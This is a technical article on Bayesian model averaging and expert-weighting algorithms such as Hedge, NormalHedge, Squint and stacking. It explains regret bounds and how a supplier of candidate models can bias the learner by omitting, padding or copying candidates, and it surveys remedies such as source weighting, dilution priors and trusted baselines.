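# How the choice of candidate world models steers a Bayesian or expert-weighting agent

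## Weighted mixtures, regret, and who supplies the candidates

A Bayesian agent predicts by averaging over a set of hypotheses about how the world works, weighting each one by how well it has predicted so far. Expert-weighting algorithms, which computer scientists developed from the late 1980s onward, apply the same idea to a panel of forecasters whose methods may be unknown. Both kinds of agent learn by shifting weight among the members of a set, and neither can give weight to anything outside it. Whoever chooses the set therefore has some influence over what the agent predicts and does.

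A candidate is a hypothesis, world model or expert in the agent's set. The supplier is whoever decides which candidates the agent gets. This may be the designer who writes the list before the agent starts, an operator who adds to it later, a persuader who offers explanations of known facts, or the experts themselves when they choose what to report. The standard theorems limit only part of the supplier's influence, because they compare the agent with its own candidates and no others.

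### A forecaster with three weather models

Suppose that each evening a forecaster must publish the probability of rain for the next day. She has three computer models, A, B and C, and does not know which is best. Before any data come in, she gives A half of her trust and B and C a quarter each. These shares are the prior weights. She publishes the mixture, which is the average of the models' predictions weighted by their current weights. On the first evening the models give rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the mixture is 0.4 + 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.575.

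The next day it rains. She scores each forecast by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in nats. The loss is zero for a forecast that was certain and right, and it grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Model A's loss is 0.22 nats, B's is 0.69, C's is 1.61 and the mixture's is 0.55. She then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave to rain and rescaling the results to add up to one. Model A's weight rises to 0.696 and C's falls to 0.087. The second day is dry, which reduces A's lead.

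| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Rain probability, day 1 (rain) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.575 |
| Weight after day 1 | 0.696 | 0.217 | 0.087 | |
| Rain probability, day 2 (dry) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.513 |
| Weight after day 2 | 0.571 | 0.268 | 0.161 | |
| Total log loss in nats | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.71 | 1.27 |

Whether 1.27 nats is a good result depends on how hard the weather was to predict. To judge this, classical statistics assumes that the outcomes come from a random process with stable properties. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, drop that assumption and let the outcomes come from any mechanism, including one that reacts to the forecaster's behaviour. This leaves no obvious baseline, so they use the candidates as the baseline. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement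 Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, do the same, because without assumptions about the data one can prove nothing meaningful about the total loss itself.

Regret is the agent's total loss minus that of the best candidate in its set. In the table, the best candidate is A, so the forecaster's regret is 1.27 − 1.14 = 0.13 nats. It also did slightly worse than B but much better than C.

When a true random process does exist, we can also measure a model by its KL divergence, the expected extra log loss per observation from using the model's distribution instead of the true one. If the true chance of rain is p and a model gives q, the KL divergence is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). A model that gives 0.5 every day in a place where it rains on 70% of days has a KL divergence of 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or about 0.082 nats a day. This adds up to about 30 nats over a year.

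### The bound for a Bayesian mixture

The forecaster's regret cannot grow beyond a fixed limit, whatever the weather does. To see why, write D for the whole record of outcomes, P_i(D) for the product of the probabilities that candidate i gave to them day by day, and w_i for its prior weight. The mixture's own product, M(D), turns out to be a plain weighted average of the candidates' products. This holds because the update on each day divides by exactly the probability that the mixture gave to that day's outcome, so the divisions cancel when one multiplies the days together. In the table, 0.575 × 0.487 = 0.28, and the direct sum 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.18 is also 0.28. The bound then takes three lines:

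1. M(D) = w_1 P_1(D) + … + w_N P_N(D).
2. Every term is at least zero, so M(D) ≥ w_i P_i(D) for each candidate i.
3. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, (mixture's total log loss) ≤ (candidate i's total log loss) + ln(1/w_i).

Foster and Rakhlin give this proof for equal prior weights, where the excess is at most ln N for N candidates, and call it arguably the simplest result in online learning. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), a paper on data compression, derives the version with unequal weights. In *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994) proved that for log loss the best achievable worst-case excess approaches ln N as the numbers of candidates and rounds grow, so no other way of combining the candidates does much better in the worst case.

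The term ln(1/w_i) does not depend on the number of days, so the agent's total loss exceeds candidate i's by at most a fixed amount. The logarithm keeps that amount small even when the candidate's prior weight is low. With 16 candidates at equal weights, the forecaster loses at most ln 16 = 2.77 nats more than the best of them, whether it runs for ten days or ten thousand. With a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is still only 13.8 nats. If the correct probability is 70%, a candidate that gives 70% and starts with that weight gains about 0.082 nats a day on average against a single alternative that always gives 0.5, and their weights become equal after roughly 170 days.

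If one candidate is the true process, the regret bound also limits how far the agent's predictions can be from the truth. Foster and Rakhlin show that the expected sum of the agent's KL divergences from the true distribution, over all rounds, is no larger than its expected regret. For 16 equally weighted candidates, this sum is at most 2.77 nats, so the average daily error must shrink towards zero. If the set is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the true process, the regret bound still holds but the agent's predictions need not approach the truth.

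### Hedge, for other kinds of loss

Log loss suits an agent that publishes probabilities. Many agents instead make a decision and bear the consequences, as a road crew does when it chooses whether to grit the roads, and the natural loss is then a number between 0 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi introduce this case with a simple version. Sixteen models each predict rain or no rain, and the agent knows that one of them never errs. It follows the majority of the models that have been right every time. Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half of those models were also wrong and drop out, so it makes at most four mistakes before only the perfect model is left.

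Hedge reduces a candidate's weight gradually, because all real models err sometimes and a rule that discarded each one at its first mistake would soon have none left. After every round, it multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where the learning rate η sets how fast weights respond to losses. It then either averages the candidates' predictions by weight or picks one candidate at random with probabilities equal to the weights. Averaging works when the loss is convex, because the loss of the average prediction is then no more than the average of the candidates' losses. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc, 2015) state the standard bound for convex losses in [0,1]. Random picking does not require convexity, and the bound then applies to the expected loss.

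With prior weights w_i, after T rounds the agent's excess over any candidate i is at most

ln(1/w_i)/η + ηT/8.

The proof tracks the sum W of the weights before rescaling, which starts at 1. At the end, W is at least candidate i's share, w_i exp(−η L_i), where L_i is that candidate's total loss. Each round multiplies W by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality about bounded random quantities that *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) uses at the same step, shows that this factor is at most exp(−η × average loss + η²/8). Multiplying the T factors gives an upper limit on W in terms of the agent's total loss. Comparing this with the lower limit, taking logarithms and dividing by η yields the bound.

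As η rises, the first term falls because the agent moves away from its prior weights sooner, and the second grows because the agent reacts more to noise. For equal prior weights, η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the bound, which becomes √(T ln N / 2). With N = 16 and T = 10,000, the learning rate is about 0.047 and the excess is at most about 118, or 0.012 per round. The bound per round keeps falling as T grows.

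Prior weights matter more here than they do under log loss. At η = 0.047, each nat of ln(1/w_i) can increase the loss by as much as 21 units. If the best of the 16 models starts with a weight of 1/1000 instead of 1/16, the bound at this learning rate rises from 118 to about 206. The agent could lower that bound by raising η, but it would have to know beforehand that its best candidate had a low weight.

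The constants differ between texts. Seldin (2026) first proves a bound of √(2T ln N) in *Machine Learning*, which is twice the sharper bound and would give 235 in the example, and leaves the sharper bound as an exercise. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) has η/2 where the sharper bound has η/8. When the agent does not know T in advance, it can lower the learning rate over time. Chernov (2010) shows in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* that the excess is then at most √(T ln N), or 167 in the example.

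No algorithm can improve on √(T ln N / 2) in general. Seldin describes the example that proves this, in which the candidates' losses are coin flips. Over 10,000 rounds, every strategy loses 5,000 on average, but the best of 16 candidates loses about 88 fewer on average. This gap approaches √(T ln N / 2) as T and N grow. The agent has sizeable regret here even though it overlooked no skilled candidate.

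Seldin attributes Hedge to Vovk (1990) and Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended Littlestone and Warmuth's rule from prediction to the general problem of dividing resources among options.

### Bayesian updating as a case of Hedge

Log loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that a candidate gave to what happened. With η set to 1, Hedge's factor exp(−η × loss) therefore equals P. Multiplying each weight by P and rescaling is Bayes' rule, so the weights are posterior probabilities. Foster and Rakhlin note that Hedge at this setting, with averaged predictions, is exactly the Bayesian mixture. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) notes that Vovk's more general Aggregating Algorithm also reduces to Bayesian mixtures under log loss.

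The Bayesian forecaster's bound is nevertheless 2.77 nats at any horizon, while Hedge's bound, for losses in [0,1], grows with √T. The difference comes from the step of the Hedge proof that uses Hoeffding's lemma to bound the factor by which W shrinks in a round. With log loss and η = 1, that factor is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, which is the mixture's own probability. The step becomes an equality, so the proof doesn't need Hoeffding's lemma and the term ηT/8 disappears.

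Other losses share this advantage if they are exp-concave, which means that exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the prediction. Log loss is exp-concave for every η up to 1, according to *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025). *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) states that for exp-concave losses and any prior weights, the excess over candidate i is at most ln(1/w_i)/η, which does not depend on T. According to Haussler and colleagues, Vovk's algorithm has an excess of at most (ln N)/2 under square loss, but under absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome, every algorithm has a worst-case excess that grows with √(T ln N).

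Log loss has its own drawback, which is that it has no upper limit. If a candidate gives probability zero to something that then happens, its loss is infinite, and Bayes' rule sets its weight to zero permanently, even if all its other forecasts were right.

### What a small regret leaves open

All these bounds hold for every sequence of outcomes and for candidates from any source. Haussler and colleagues allow the experts to be learning programs or people with private information, and the agent sees only their predictions. If the set includes a good model with a reasonable weight, the agent's total loss will be nearly as low as that model's, even if a supplier fills the rest of the set with bad candidates.

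However, the guarantee only limits Hedge's loss relative to that of the best candidate. Suppose the best of 16 models loses 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds. Hedge then loses at most about 1,118. If a supplier replaces the list with one whose best model loses 4,000, Hedge can lose up to about 4,118, even though the limit on its regret is still about 118. Haussler and colleagues allow for this one case, writing that their algorithm "can make a large loss if none of the experts is good".

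Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, cite evidence of a "wet bias" among commercial weather forecasters, who report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain. Suppose every model on the list has this bias. On each day when the true chance is 5%, the mixture also gives 25%, and its expected log loss is about 0.14 nats higher than that of a 5% forecast, or 144 nats higher over a thousand such days. Its regret over those days is exactly zero, because regret compares the mixture only with the models on the list. The forecaster's records make only that comparison, so they contain no sign that an unbiased model would have done better.

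In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) describe systematic bias in a predefined set of models as a source of error that an agent cannot remove by collecting more observations. They restate an earlier theorem of Hutter's, by which the mixture's total squared prediction error is at most the smallest value, over all candidates, of ln(1/w_i) plus the KL divergence between the true environment and that candidate over the whole period. The first term stays fixed over time, but the second keeps growing unless the supplier has included a candidate that predicts as the true environment does.

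Seldin treats the choice of candidates as a design step that comes before learning and relies on domain knowledge and experience. He also explains why the list should not include everything, using the example of a coach who picks an archer for a competition after seeing each one take a single shot. The coach wants some good archers in the group, but if there are too many poor ones, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Someone has to decide which candidates to include, and that decision can just as easily be careless or self-interested as expert.

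An agent that acts has a further difficulty, because it sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes. A rain forecaster can score every model every day, since the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. But in an example from Foster and Rakhlin, a doctor sees only the effect of the treatment she prescribes. Two candidate models that agree about that treatment but disagree about the alternative will keep the same relative weights until she prescribes the alternative.

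A supplier who wants to steer the agent has six levers:

- Omission: a model missing from the list has a weight of zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite.
- The number of candidates: a list of 1,600 in place of 16 raises the Hedge bound in the example from 118 to 192, and copies of one model add their weights together.
- The prior weights: a low one delays a good candidate, and a high one lets a bad candidate decide the early rounds.
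- The time of entry: an operator can add a model after years of data, with whatever weight the entry rule allows.
- Predictions for situations the agent never visits: no observation can count against them.
- Conduct once trusted: an expert can forecast well until it has most of the weight and then change its behaviour.

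## A supplied list of forecasters: omission, padding and copies

In the simplest case, a third party supplies the agent with a fixed list of forecasters before the first round. The forecasters do not react to the agent or to the weights it gives them, and the agent sees how well each one does in every round. The supplier can still leave out a good forecaster, add many useless ones, or enter a bad one many times. Omission can harm the agent far more than the other two changes.

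### Leaving out a good forecaster

Suppose ten forecasters predict rain or no rain, and each error counts as a loss of 1. The agent uses Hedge, picking one forecaster at random by weight each day. The best forecaster on the list errs on 30% of days, but the supplier has left out one that errs on 10%. Over 10,000 days, the best listed forecaster makes about 3,000 errors. The Hedge bound allows the agent an expected 107 more, so its regret is at most about 0.011 a day. The omitted forecaster would have made only 1,000 errors, so the agent can expect to make at least 2,000 more errors, or 0.2 a day, than if it had followed that forecaster.

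Neither a different learning rate nor more data closes this gap, because the agent can compare its record only with those of the listed forecasters. Its error rate would also be 30% if the weather were hard to predict, so the agent can't tell from that rate whether a better forecaster was left off the list.

### Padding the list

Suppose the supplier includes the good forecaster but adds 1,000 useless ones to the original ten. This raises ln N from 2.3 to 6.9 and the Hedge bound by a factor of √(6.9/2.3), or about 1.7. Over 10,000 days, the bound rises from 107 to 186. This increase of 79 errors is small compared with the 2,000 from omission. Padding would raise the bound by 2,000 only if the list had more than 10^385 entries.

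For a Bayesian agent with equal prior weights, the limit on total excess log loss also rises from 2.3 to 6.9 nats, however many predictions the agent makes. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) calls the effect model dilution, because the probability of every model, including the best one, falls as the set grows. The statistician Edward George points out in *Dilution Priors* (2010) that the ratio between any two models' probabilities stays the same. Padding therefore doesn't change which listed model ends up most probable.

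The number of bad forecasters on a list can overstate the risk that one of them does well by luck. Seldin notes that similar prediction rules tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so a thousand near-identical bad forecasters are little more likely to have a winning streak than a single one.

Padding does much more harm when the agent sees only the result of the option it picks, a setting called a multi-armed bandit, in which the options are called arms. The agent must try each arm several times to find out how good it is. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, recall that the best achievable regret grows in proportion to the number of arms, whereas Hedge's bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. They analyse UCB1, a standard rule that picks the arm with the highest average reward plus a bonus for arms it has seldom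 tried. Over T rounds, UCB1's regret can grow in proportion to T once the number of poor arms is of the order of T/ln T. For 10,000 rounds, T/ln T is about 1,100.

### Entering the same forecaster many times

Copies make identical predictions, so their weights rise and fall together. If a list has one good forecaster and 99 copies of a bad one at equal weights, the agent behaves exactly as if the bad one had a prior weight of 0.99. If the good forecaster gains 0.1 nats a round on the bad one, the ratio of its weight to the copies' total weight after t rounds is exp(0.1t)/99. This ratio reaches one at t = ln 99/0.1, or about 46 rounds.

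| Copies of the bad forecaster | Prior weight of the good one | Rounds until it overtakes the copies | Limit on the agent's excess log loss over the good one, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 46 | 4.61 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 92 | 9.21 |

Supplying a hundred times as many copies gains the supplier only another 46 rounds. Copying therefore matters most when data are scarce. In an example from *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017), the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidates are normal distributions with the same variance and means 1, 2, and so on up to 8. The candidate with mean 3 is closest to the truth. It gains on the one with mean 4 by an average of (0.6² − 0.4²)/2 = 0.1 nats per observation, the same rate as above. After 15 observations its average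 lead is 1.5 nats, which multiplies its relative weight by 4.5, so five copies of the candidate with mean 4 are enough to cancel that lead. When Yao and colleagues added such copies in a simulation with 15 observations, the Bayesian average moved towards the copied model and predicted less well.

### Bounds against the best fraction of the list

The N in the Hedge bound's ln N term includes every copy of a forecaster. Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu (2009), in *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm*, proposed a measure of regret that avoids this. Their measure, the regret to the top ε-quantile, ranks the N forecasters from best to worst and compares the agent with the one at position εN, where ε is between 0 and 1. If a list of 1,010 contains 101 copies of each of ten forecasters and ε = 1/10, the agent is compared with the 101st best, which does as well as the best because it is a copy of it.

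Hedge can meet this standard for any one value of ε. At least a fraction ε of the list has done as well as the forecaster at position εN, so the sum of the weights before rescaling is at least ε exp(−ηL), where L is that forecaster's total loss. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and with the right learning rate the bound becomes √(T ln(1/ε)/2). For the list of 1,010 copies, the bound falls from 186 to 107, the same as for the original ten. *Comparator-Adaptive Φ-Regret* (2025) cites a proof that no algorithm can beat the order √(T ln(1/ε)) in the worst case. But Hedge needs a different learning rate for each ε, and the agent doesn't know beforehand how many forecasters are good or how many are copies.

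NormalHedge, an algorithm designed by Chaudhuri and colleagues, needs no such choice. Let R_i be the agent's total loss minus forecaster i's. NormalHedge gives each forecaster a score of exp(R_i²/2c) if R_i is positive and 1 otherwise, and after every round it sets c so that the average score is e. It weights forecasters in proportion to R_i times the score, and gives no weight to any that have done worse than the agent. If R is the regret to the top ε-quantile, a fraction ε of the list has a score of at least exp(R²/2c). The average score is e, so ε exp(R²/2c) ≤ e, and therefore R ≤ √(2c(1 + ln(1/ε))). Chaudhuri and colleagues also bound how fast c can grow, and conclude that over long runs the bound on R approaches √(3T(1 + ln(1/ε))) for every ε at once. Its leading term is 315 in the example, about three times the bound for a Hedge agent that knew the right ε.

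Chaudhuri and colleagues tested NormalHedge on 126 distinct actions over 32,768 rounds and copied all the actions equally often. NormalHedge's results did not change, because equal copying leaves the average score the same. A version of Hedge that set its learning rate from the total number of actions, including copies, did worse as the copies multiplied, except when there was only one distinct good action. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the decline entirely to the learning rate, since Hedge would also have been unaffected if it had set the rate from the number of distinct actions.

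A supplier can defeat this protection by copying unevenly. Suppose five of ten forecasters are good, so ε = 1/2 and ln(1/ε) = 0.69. If the supplier adds 990 copies of a bad one, the good ones make up 1/200 of the list, ln(1/ε) rises to 5.3, and the bound for a well-tuned Hedge rises from 59 to 163. With one good forecaster and 99 copies of a bad one, ε is 1/100 and the quantile bound is no better than the ordinary one. Extra copies of good forecasters help the agent because they raise ε.

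The Squint algorithm makes it possible to correct for uneven copying, because its bound uses the combined prior weight of the good forecasters instead of the fraction ε. Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, designed it to work with any prior weights and to average over many learning rates. It rewards a forecaster for its lead over the agent and penalizes variability in that lead. Their proof sketch gives a regret of about 2√(V ln(1/π)), where π is the prior weight of the good group and V is the sum over all rounds of the squared difference between the agent's loss and the group's. V is at most T and stops growing once the agent's weights settle on a clear winner.

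*A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (2026) gives the full bound with its constants. For 10,000 rounds and ε = 1/10, the bound is about 596 if V is as large as possible and about 83 if V is 100. So Squint's worst-case guarantee is much weaker than a well-tuned Hedge's, but its bound is tighter on easy data. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) aims for the same combination for NormalHedge.

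### Weight per source

Squint and the adaptive version of NormalHedge in *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) both accept any prior weights, so the agent can divide its weight first among sources and then among each source's forecasters. If the good forecaster comes from one source and the 99 copies from another, each source gets 1/2 and each copy gets 1/198. The limit on the agent's excess log loss over the good forecaster falls from 4.61 to 0.69 nats, and more copies from the same source don't change it.

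Shin and colleagues study this remedy for bandits in which a source earns reward whenever the agent picks one of its arms. Under UCB1, a source always gains by entering more copies, because the rule explores each registered arm separately. Picking a source at random in each round and then choosing among its arms removes this incentive, but the agent never visits poor sources any less often. Their Hierarchical UCB applies the UCB rule to the sources' average rewards and then again to the arms of the chosen source. No source gains by copying under this rule, and when no source copies, regret over T rounds grows only as ln T. They also give a more cautious variant whose regret is of order √T ln T even if sources copy anyway.

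To weight forecasters by source, the agent has to know which source each one came from. A supplier who registers under a hundred names gets a hundred shares of the weight, so the agent also needs to cap the damage that any one name can do. When a single party supplies the whole list, weighting by source gives no protection against copies within it, and the agent has to recognize copies by what they predict.

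### Dilution priors for similar models

George proposed dilution priors for this purpose. A dilution prior gives each neighbourhood of similar models roughly the same weight and splits that weight among the models in it, instead of weighting every model equally.

George's example is a set of regression models, each using a different subset of the possible predictors. The first predictor is unrelated to the others, which are nearly identical to one another. With two predictors there are four models, and equal weighting gives 1/4 to the model that uses only the first predictor. With eleven predictors there are 2,048 models and that model's weight falls to 1/2,048, even though the nine added predictors contribute almost no new information. If that model is the right one, the limit on the agent's excess log loss rises from 1.39 to 7.62 nats. George would instead give a total weight of 1/4 to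 each of four groups of models: those with no predictors, the first alone, one or more of the others, and the first together with one or more of the others.

*Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) and *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describe similar schemes that first assign weight to each cluster and then split it evenly among the cluster's models. George also suggests a more general rule that needs no clusters and weights each model in proportion to the sum of its distances from the others. Three equidistant models get 1/3 each. If the third moves to coincide with the second, the first gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

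This rule reduces the effect of copying but doesn't eliminate it. If the supplier enters the third of three equidistant models 99 times, that model's total weight rises from 1/3 to just under 1/2, compared with 98% under equal weights. The rule also favours models that are unlike the others, so a supplier can gain weight by submitting an outlandish one. George himself advises against using dilution priors to compare two models, because their relative standing should not depend on whether a third is on the list.

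A supplier can get near-copies past any fixed similarity cutoff by making them just different enough. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) addresses this for online posts by grouping them at many cutoffs and averaging the resulting weights.

Dilution may change what an agent believes more than how well it predicts. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports a comparison by Moser and Hofmarcher in which a uniform prior and a dilution prior predicted about equally well but gave very different probabilities to individual variables.

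### Stacking

Bayes' rule weights each model by its own record. Stacking, which Yao and colleagues extended from single-number predictions to whole probability distributions, chooses the weights whose mixture predicts best. With n observations it looks for the non-negative weights w_k, adding up to one, that maximize

(1/n) Σ_i ln(Σ_k w_k p_k(y_i)),

where p_k(y_i) is the probability, or probability density, that model k gives to observation i after being fitted to all the others. Two copies of a model have the same p_k, so only the sum of their weights affects the result. The best mixture is therefore the same however many copies the supplier adds. In the simulation with 15 observations, stacking's predictions stayed the same apart from numerical noise.

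Stacking can also make up for some omissions. If no model on the list gives a 70% chance of rain, the agent can still produce that forecast by averaging models that give 50% and 90%. Yao (2019) explains in *Bayesian Aggregation* that the benefit of stacking depends only on the range of predictions these combinations can reach. To hide a good forecast from a stacking agent, a supplier must also leave out any models the agent could combine to produce it. In the example with normal distributions, no weighting of the eight candidates reproduces the true distribution, but stacking comes closer than Bayesian averaging in all but the smallest samples.

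Stacking's guarantees are weaker than Hedge's. They apply as the sample grows and require data with stable statistical properties, whereas Hedge's bound holds for every sequence. Yao and colleagues found stacking unstable in very small samples, and their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Copies of a model don't affect stacking, but padding the list with different weak models still can. They advise against large lists of weak models and recommend building a few good models, or one larger model that contains the weak ones as special cases.

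### A trusted baseline

An agent that has a forecaster of its own can limit the damage without inspecting the list at all. Suppose it gives its own candidate a prior weight of 1/2 and divides the other half among the supplied forecasters in any way. The limit of ln(1/w_i) on a Bayesian mixture's excess log loss over candidate i then gives

(agent's total log loss) ≤ (own candidate's total log loss) + ln 2.

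The supplier's list can increase the agent's total loss by no more than 0.69 nats, whatever is on the list and however many rounds there are. This limit depends only on the weight of the agent's own candidate, so it holds for omission, padding and copies. Giving that candidate more weight lowers the limit but makes the agent slower to adopt a better forecaster from the list.

| Prior weight on the agent's own candidate | Most the list can cost the agent, in nats | Increase in the limit on excess loss over a listed forecaster, in nats |
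|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The cap applies to the running total. If supplied forecasters have already reduced the agent's loss by 5 nats compared with its own candidate, they can increase it by up to 5.69 nats on a single later day.

For losses between 0 and 1, a prior weight of 1/2 is not enough to give a fixed cap, because Hedge's bound relative to the baseline still grows with √T. A related rule called Prod can provide one. *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) gives a version that starts with a weight of 1 − η on the baseline and shares η among K other forecasters. Each round it multiplies a forecaster's weight by 1 + η × (baseline's loss − forecaster's loss), so the baseline's own weight before rescaling never changes. The proof takes three steps:

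1. The sum of the weights is always at least 1 − η, because the baseline alone has that much.
2. Each round multiplies the sum by 1 + η × (baseline's loss − agent's loss), so after T rounds it is at most exp(η × (baseline's total loss − agent's total loss)).
3. Combining the two limits, the agent's total loss exceeds the baseline's by at most −ln(1 − η)/η, which is close to 1 for small η.

Giving the baseline a high starting weight loosens the bound relative to the supplied forecasters. With ten forecasters, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.026, the agent loses at most about 1 unit more than the baseline, but up to about 489 more than the best forecaster on the list, compared with 107 for Hedge. The high starting weight is essential for keeping the loss relative to the baseline this small. With a starting weight of 1/2 on the baseline, the cap on that loss would be ln 2/η, or 27 units in this example,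 and would grow with √T when η is tuned to the horizon T. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) compares the two starting points in a simulation. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) applies the same idea to bidding, with a strategy of always bidding zero as the baseline.

The log-loss guarantee covers only predictions whose outcomes do not depend on what the agent does. It compares the agent with its own candidate on the record that occurred, and an agent that acts helps to produce that record. Suppose a farmer must choose each day between two pumps. Her own model correctly gives pump A a 60% chance of working and pump B a 90% chance. A supplied model gives A the same chance but gives B none. With half the weight on each model, she puts B's chance at 45%, so she uses A. Both models make the same prediction about A every day, so their weights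 never change. Her excess log loss is zero, but over 1,000 days she has a working pump on about 300 fewer days than if she had relied on her own model.

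## A Bayesian whose candidates all miss the truth

An agent that weights its candidates by their track records will eventually trust one of them, even if all of them are wrong. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved which one it will be, so someone who supplies the candidates and knows the true process can predict which error the agent will adopt.

### Berk's theorem

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed process and the agent does not influence them, the agent's posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) restates this theorem.

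For a finite list, the proof is short. Write K_i for the KL divergence of candidate i. Each observation changes the logarithm of the ratio between two candidates' weights by the difference in their log losses. The average of these differences approaches K_j − K_i, by the law of large numbers, so after n observations

ln(weight of i / weight of j) ≈ ln(w_i/w_j) + n(K_j − K_i).

If candidate i is closer to the truth, this grows without limit. The argument requires both candidates to have positive prior weights and finite divergences, and infinite sets of candidates need further conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that the strongest known theorems for misspecified sets have much stricter conditions than those for sets that contain the truth.

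Take a coin that lands heads on 60% of tosses, and an agent with two equally weighted candidates, which give heads a probability of 0.5 and 0.8. The divergences are

- for 0.5: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020 nats
- for 0.8: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 nats.

The first candidate gains an average of 0.0845 nats per toss over the 0.8 candidate. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds in its favour are exp(8.45), or about 4,700 to one. The 0.8 candidate leads instead if 67 or more of the 100 tosses are heads, which happens about 9% of the time.

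If the supplier wants the agent to believe in 0.8, it can replace the 0.5 candidate with one that gives heads a probability of 0.3, whose divergence is 0.192. The same 60 heads then favour 0.8 by about 6,200 to one. In both cases the agent is more than 99.9% sure of a false candidate. Posterior weights add up to one, so they only show how the candidates compare with one another.

The agent can become just as certain when its candidates are equally far from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen consider a fair coin and two candidates that put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. They calculate that after n tosses there is at least a 32% chance that one candidate's weight has fallen to about 2^(−√n/2) or less. For 10,000 tosses, that weight is less than one part in 10^15.

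To detect the error, the agent has to test its favourite against the data instead of against its rivals. If a coin is fair, 60 heads in 100 tosses is two standard deviations above the expected number, and 600 in 1,000 is more than six. Such a test can show that the favourite is wrong, but it doesn't supply a better candidate.

### The closest candidate and the best decision

KL divergence measures how well a candidate predicts under log loss, but a candidate that predicts better can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a ticket costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if the 60% coin lands heads. Buying it gains 5 cents a toss on average. An agent that has settled on 0.5 expects to lose 5 cents and declines, while an agent that believed in 0.8 would buy. The 0.8 candidate therefore leads to the better decision, even though its KL divergence from the truth is about five times as large. If the ticket cost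 70 cents, the agent that believed in 0.8 would still buy, and would lose 10 cents a toss on average.

For some tasks, the closest candidate is also the best one to act on. Grünwald and van Ommen give the example of linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input variables and assumes normally distributed noise with variance σ². If R is a candidate's expected squared error, its expected log loss is

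R/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

For any given σ², the formula with the lowest log loss therefore also has the lowest squared error. The best value of σ² is R, so the closest candidate's σ² is also a correct estimate of its accuracy. Even though the closest candidate has these properties, Grünwald and van Ommen found in simulations that a Bayesian can do badly on squared error when the assumptions about noise are wrong.

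### A regression that trusts the wrong models

Their candidates were linear models that used the first p of 50 input variables, with one model for each p from 0 to 50. In each model, the noise had the same variance everywhere. The prior on p fell slowly as p grew. The coefficients had normal priors centred on zero, and the noise variance had an inverse gamma prior, a standard choice.

For each observation, the computer simulated a fair coin toss. On heads, it set all the inputs and the outcome to zero. On tails, it drew the inputs from a standard normal distribution and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20. The noise variance therefore differed between observations, which made every candidate wrong. But the model with four variables contained the right formula and the right overall variance of 1/40, and it was the closest to the truth.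 In a control experiment, the computer generated every observation as on tails but with noise variance 1/40, so the set of candidates contained the true process. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs and repeated both experiments with 100 variables.

Standard Bayes did very well in the control experiment. With the wrong models, it put most of its weight on those with too many variables, and its squared error was about three times that of the best candidate until about 100 observations. It also overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 variables than with 50, whereas the additional models made no visible difference in the control experiment.

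Padding can therefore do more harm here than its small effect on the log-loss bound suggests. If all the candidates are wrong and the agent cares about squared error, a supplier who adds complicated models can greatly delay the agent's recovery. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but have not proved, that the agent would never recover if there were infinitely many variables.

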